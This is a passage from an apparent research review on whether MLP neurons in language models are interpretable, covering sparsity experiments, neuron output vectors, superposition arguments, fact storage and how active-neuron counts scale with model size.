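Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token and layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router had selected and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

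If every feature were spread evenly over the layer, the activations would look roughly like random draws from a normal distribution, and the strongest 7.8% would contain only about 38% of the total squared activation. Discarding the other 62% would presumably do much more damage than was observed. The result therefore suggests that neurons are special directions in the layer, which is hard to reconcile with units spread across all the neurons, as principal components usually are.

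But the loss is an average over all tokens, so removing a weak activation that matters only for an obscure fact could have little effect on it, as with the low-curvature directions in OLMo-2. The test shows that most of a model's ordinary predictions rely on strong activations, but it doesn't show whether recall of rare facts does too.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" based on their circuits, meaning the earlier units that cause them and the later units that use them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are mixed.

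Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- Detection: a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where it fired strongly. These predictions undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, out of the damage that this method could have undone.
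- Synthesis: a model wrote new text from the description, and this text excited the neurons more than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would be enough to tell texts about Colorado from random ones. The synthesis test is more convincing, because a description that merely listed the passages where a neuron fires would help little in writing a text that activates it more strongly than any of them.

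The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the texts researchers choose. The writer would like to see the same tests on gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The objection matters most for claims about safety, where unusual inputs are the main concern. For facts, the corresponding test would use descriptions to predict neuron activity on obscure subjects, where a model has the least shared structure to rely on.

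### One neuron, one message

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Most earlier descriptions of neurons cover the inputs that make them fire.

A neuron adds the same vector w in every context, varying only in sign and strength. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 makes the token "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated contexts. It fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

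The vector w could still be a mixture. If it were the sum of a direction for "John" and one for "volcano", the neuron would push the residual stream towards both whenever it fired. To check for this, Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with the J-lens. Elie describes the underlying measurement in *J-space, open models*. You make a small change to the residual stream at a given layer, record the resulting change at the final layer, and average the response over many texts and positions. This gives a matrix J for the layer, and taking the dot product of Jw with each token's output vector shows which tokens w tends to promote.

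Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. We would expect far more if concepts were packed into neurons arbitrarily. But the J-lens describes a vector by its average influence on words, so it could miss a second contribution that matters only in particular contexts or never leads directly to a word.

They also tested whether the residual stream's directions change meaning from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This agrees with the idea that the residual stream is a running sum that all layers read in much the same way.

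### Distributed and readable at once

Shone and Dunlap confirm half of the older view about facts, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so someone examining them can see what they contribute.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, had already described a mechanism that would have this effect. They studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that each add to the scores of possible answers. A single contribution may be too weak or too unspecific to produce the right answer by itself, but the contributions all raise that answer's score. They call this constructive interference, although here the term refers to separate contributions to an answer reinforcing each other, rather than correlated features in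 a reconstruction.

Here is how this could work with four neurons. The numbers are invented and show how much each neuron adds to the score of three candidate answers:

| Neuron's topic | Italy | France | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Rome | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ancient ruins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italian culture | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Names of countries | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Italy is the top answer, and it remains so if we switch off any one of the four neurons. If we switch off both the neuron for Italian culture and the one for countries, the answer changes to Rome. No single neuron stores the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, and all four also help with other facts. The fact is therefore distributed across the neurons, but we can still understand what each one contributes.

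A fact can also be spread over neurons that aren't individually readable. In the fact-storing layers that Garcia and colleagues construct without training, random matrices determine which neurons respond to which key. Each fact is spread over all the neurons, and removing one neuron would do little harm, as in the example. But that neuron would have no topic, and its effects on different facts would be unrelated. Counting how many neurons a fact needs is not enough to distinguish such a layer from one with readable neurons.

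Storage can be sparse and readable at the level of neurons but dense at the level of weights. For example, a neuron for Italian culture responds to the Colosseum but not the pyramids because of the weights that feed it, possibly in several earlier layers. Those same weights also determine whether every other subject activates the neuron.

The several routes to an answer also make facts hard to remove. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add to the stream also detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons'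 output vectors to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These two results are independent evidence for the neurons' descriptions, because a wrongly described neuron should be of little use for either task.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer that is well trained and close to full capacity compresses extra features into nearly orthogonal directions in its residual stream, but not in its neurons.

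This compression is far more necessary in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in total, and all of them write to the same 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors per dimension. Even if each neuron had only one function, their output vectors would have to overlap unless most of them were duplicates.

Linsefors's other main reason is noise. A neuron that serves several functions causes errors in all of them, and if the stream is also in superposition, those errors add to the interference already there. A network could correct the errors along the way, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. The constructions by Hänni and colleagues do use extra layers for correction, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found only a small sign of error correction in real models. But their toy network shared its neurons among twice as many functions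 once the loss penalised large errors heavily enough, so sharing can be worthwhile despite the noise.

The last reason comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's trained weights into simpler components instead of looking for directions in its activations. Applying a method called VPD to MLP layers yielded fewer live components (ones the network still uses) than neurons. If neurons were computing in superposition, we would expect more components than neurons.

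This count is suggestive, but a method that misses components or merges several into one would also give a low count. A network with fewer components than neurons may also just have spare room. Linsefors limits the claim to networks near full capacity because the others don't need superposition, so the count is most informative if the decomposed model was nearly full.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes the opposite assumption about neurons, that each one contributes to several features depending on the context. But the interference it measures arises because many connections pass through a narrow residual stream, where Linsefors also expects superposition. The finding is therefore compatible with either view of the neurons.

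### More facts than neurons without mixed neurons

If neurons aren't in superposition, we need another explanation of how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. The simplest is that many facts have the same answer. A neuron for basketball can fire for every basketball player the model has learned about, and its output vector then makes "basketball" more likely. The neuron contributes to thousands of facts this way, even though it has only one function.

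Gardner's limit gives a rough idea of how many facts a single neuron could store. The limit is two random patterns per connection if half of the answers are "yes", so a neuron with 4,096 inputs could learn which of about 8,000 names belong to basketball players, even if nothing about a name gives a hint. The vectors for 8,000 names can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, so this depends on superposition in the residual stream, but the neuron itself represents only one feature.

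This could work even for facts with rare answers, such as exact birth dates, if the answers are split into parts. A model could have 31 neurons for days, 12 for months and 200 for years. These 243 neurons could produce 74,400 dates. Each neuron would fire for many people, and each date would need three neurons. This is the composition of independent features that Olah distinguishes from superposition. It would also produce the pattern that Shone and Dunlap found, in which a fact involves several neurons that are all related to it.

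Neither trick avoids the limit on bits. The neuron for March must fire for people born in March and for nobody else, so its input weights must contain the information needed to tell them apart from everyone else. The sharing has a different meaning, though, because the people who activate the neuron have a birth month in common, even if they are unrelated in every other respect.

Nobody has shown that language models store birth dates like this. But the example shows that comparing the number of facts with the number of neurons can't establish that neurons are mixed. Some researchers used this comparison to argue for computation in superposition.

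### More neurons per token in larger models

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit.

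In all four families of dense models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, so the number needed per token still went up about 20-fold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
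| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase comes from larger models having more layers. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed per layer rose only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

The 92.2% figure also looks less impressive because Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, though the model uses it for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share kept to 12%.

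The router may also account for some of the apparent order. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fall on few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

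These results make it harder to explain a whole prediction, since a complete list of the neurons behind one token in the largest Gemma model would have 286,000 entries. They don't show that these neurons are arbitrary mixtures, because a larger model may distinguish more aspects of a text and use separate neurons for each. We can't distinguish this from packing by counting active neurons. Inneratom-ai plans a separate study that labels neurons to test the 90% claim.

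The counts suggest that later layers seldom rely on one neuron at a time. The largest Gemma model has a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. If 4,600 neurons in a layer wrote to it with equal strength along unrelated directions, the typical interference on each would be √(4,600/5,376), or about 93% of its own signal. A later layer could hardly read a single neuron through that much noise. Real activations are very unequal, so the strongest neurons stand out more than this. Still, related neurons that push in similar directions would be much easier to read together than separately, as in the Colosseum example.

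### Readable neurons and principal components

The strongest direct evidence for explaining networks with principal components rather than neurons comes from AlexNet, an older image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of AlexNet's activations gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons, and attributes this to AlexNet's representations being distributed over neurons. Cammarata's experience with InceptionV1 is a reason not to extend this result to current networks, since changes to the architecture alone made the neurons in its last layer readable.

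The language-model neurons that Tigges, Shone and their colleagues describe can't be principal components in the strict sense. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 principal components, far fewer than the number of neurons that write to it. What a neuron represents also doesn't depend on its rank by variance. Even if a neuron for the name John rarely fires, it can be as easy to interpret as one for Italian culture.

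When Cammarata trained smaller versions of his image network, their neurons covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. The 2022 toy model instead pairs up independent features that seldom occur together when space is short. Cammarata's networks are closer to the linear network that averaged the canary and the salmon until it had enough hidden units to separate them.

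Correlations can explain the difference. The features in the basic toy model were independent, so there was nothing to gain from merging one pair rather than another. Different kinds of car share wheels, windows and surroundings, so a network with too few neurons loses less by merging them than by merging unrelated things. If language models do the same with facts, a small model should confuse an obscure chemist with other chemists more often than with an unrelated footballer. This pattern would be a sign of interpretable sharing caused by a shortage of neurons, and one can test for it by looking at a model's wrong answers, without interpreting any neurons.
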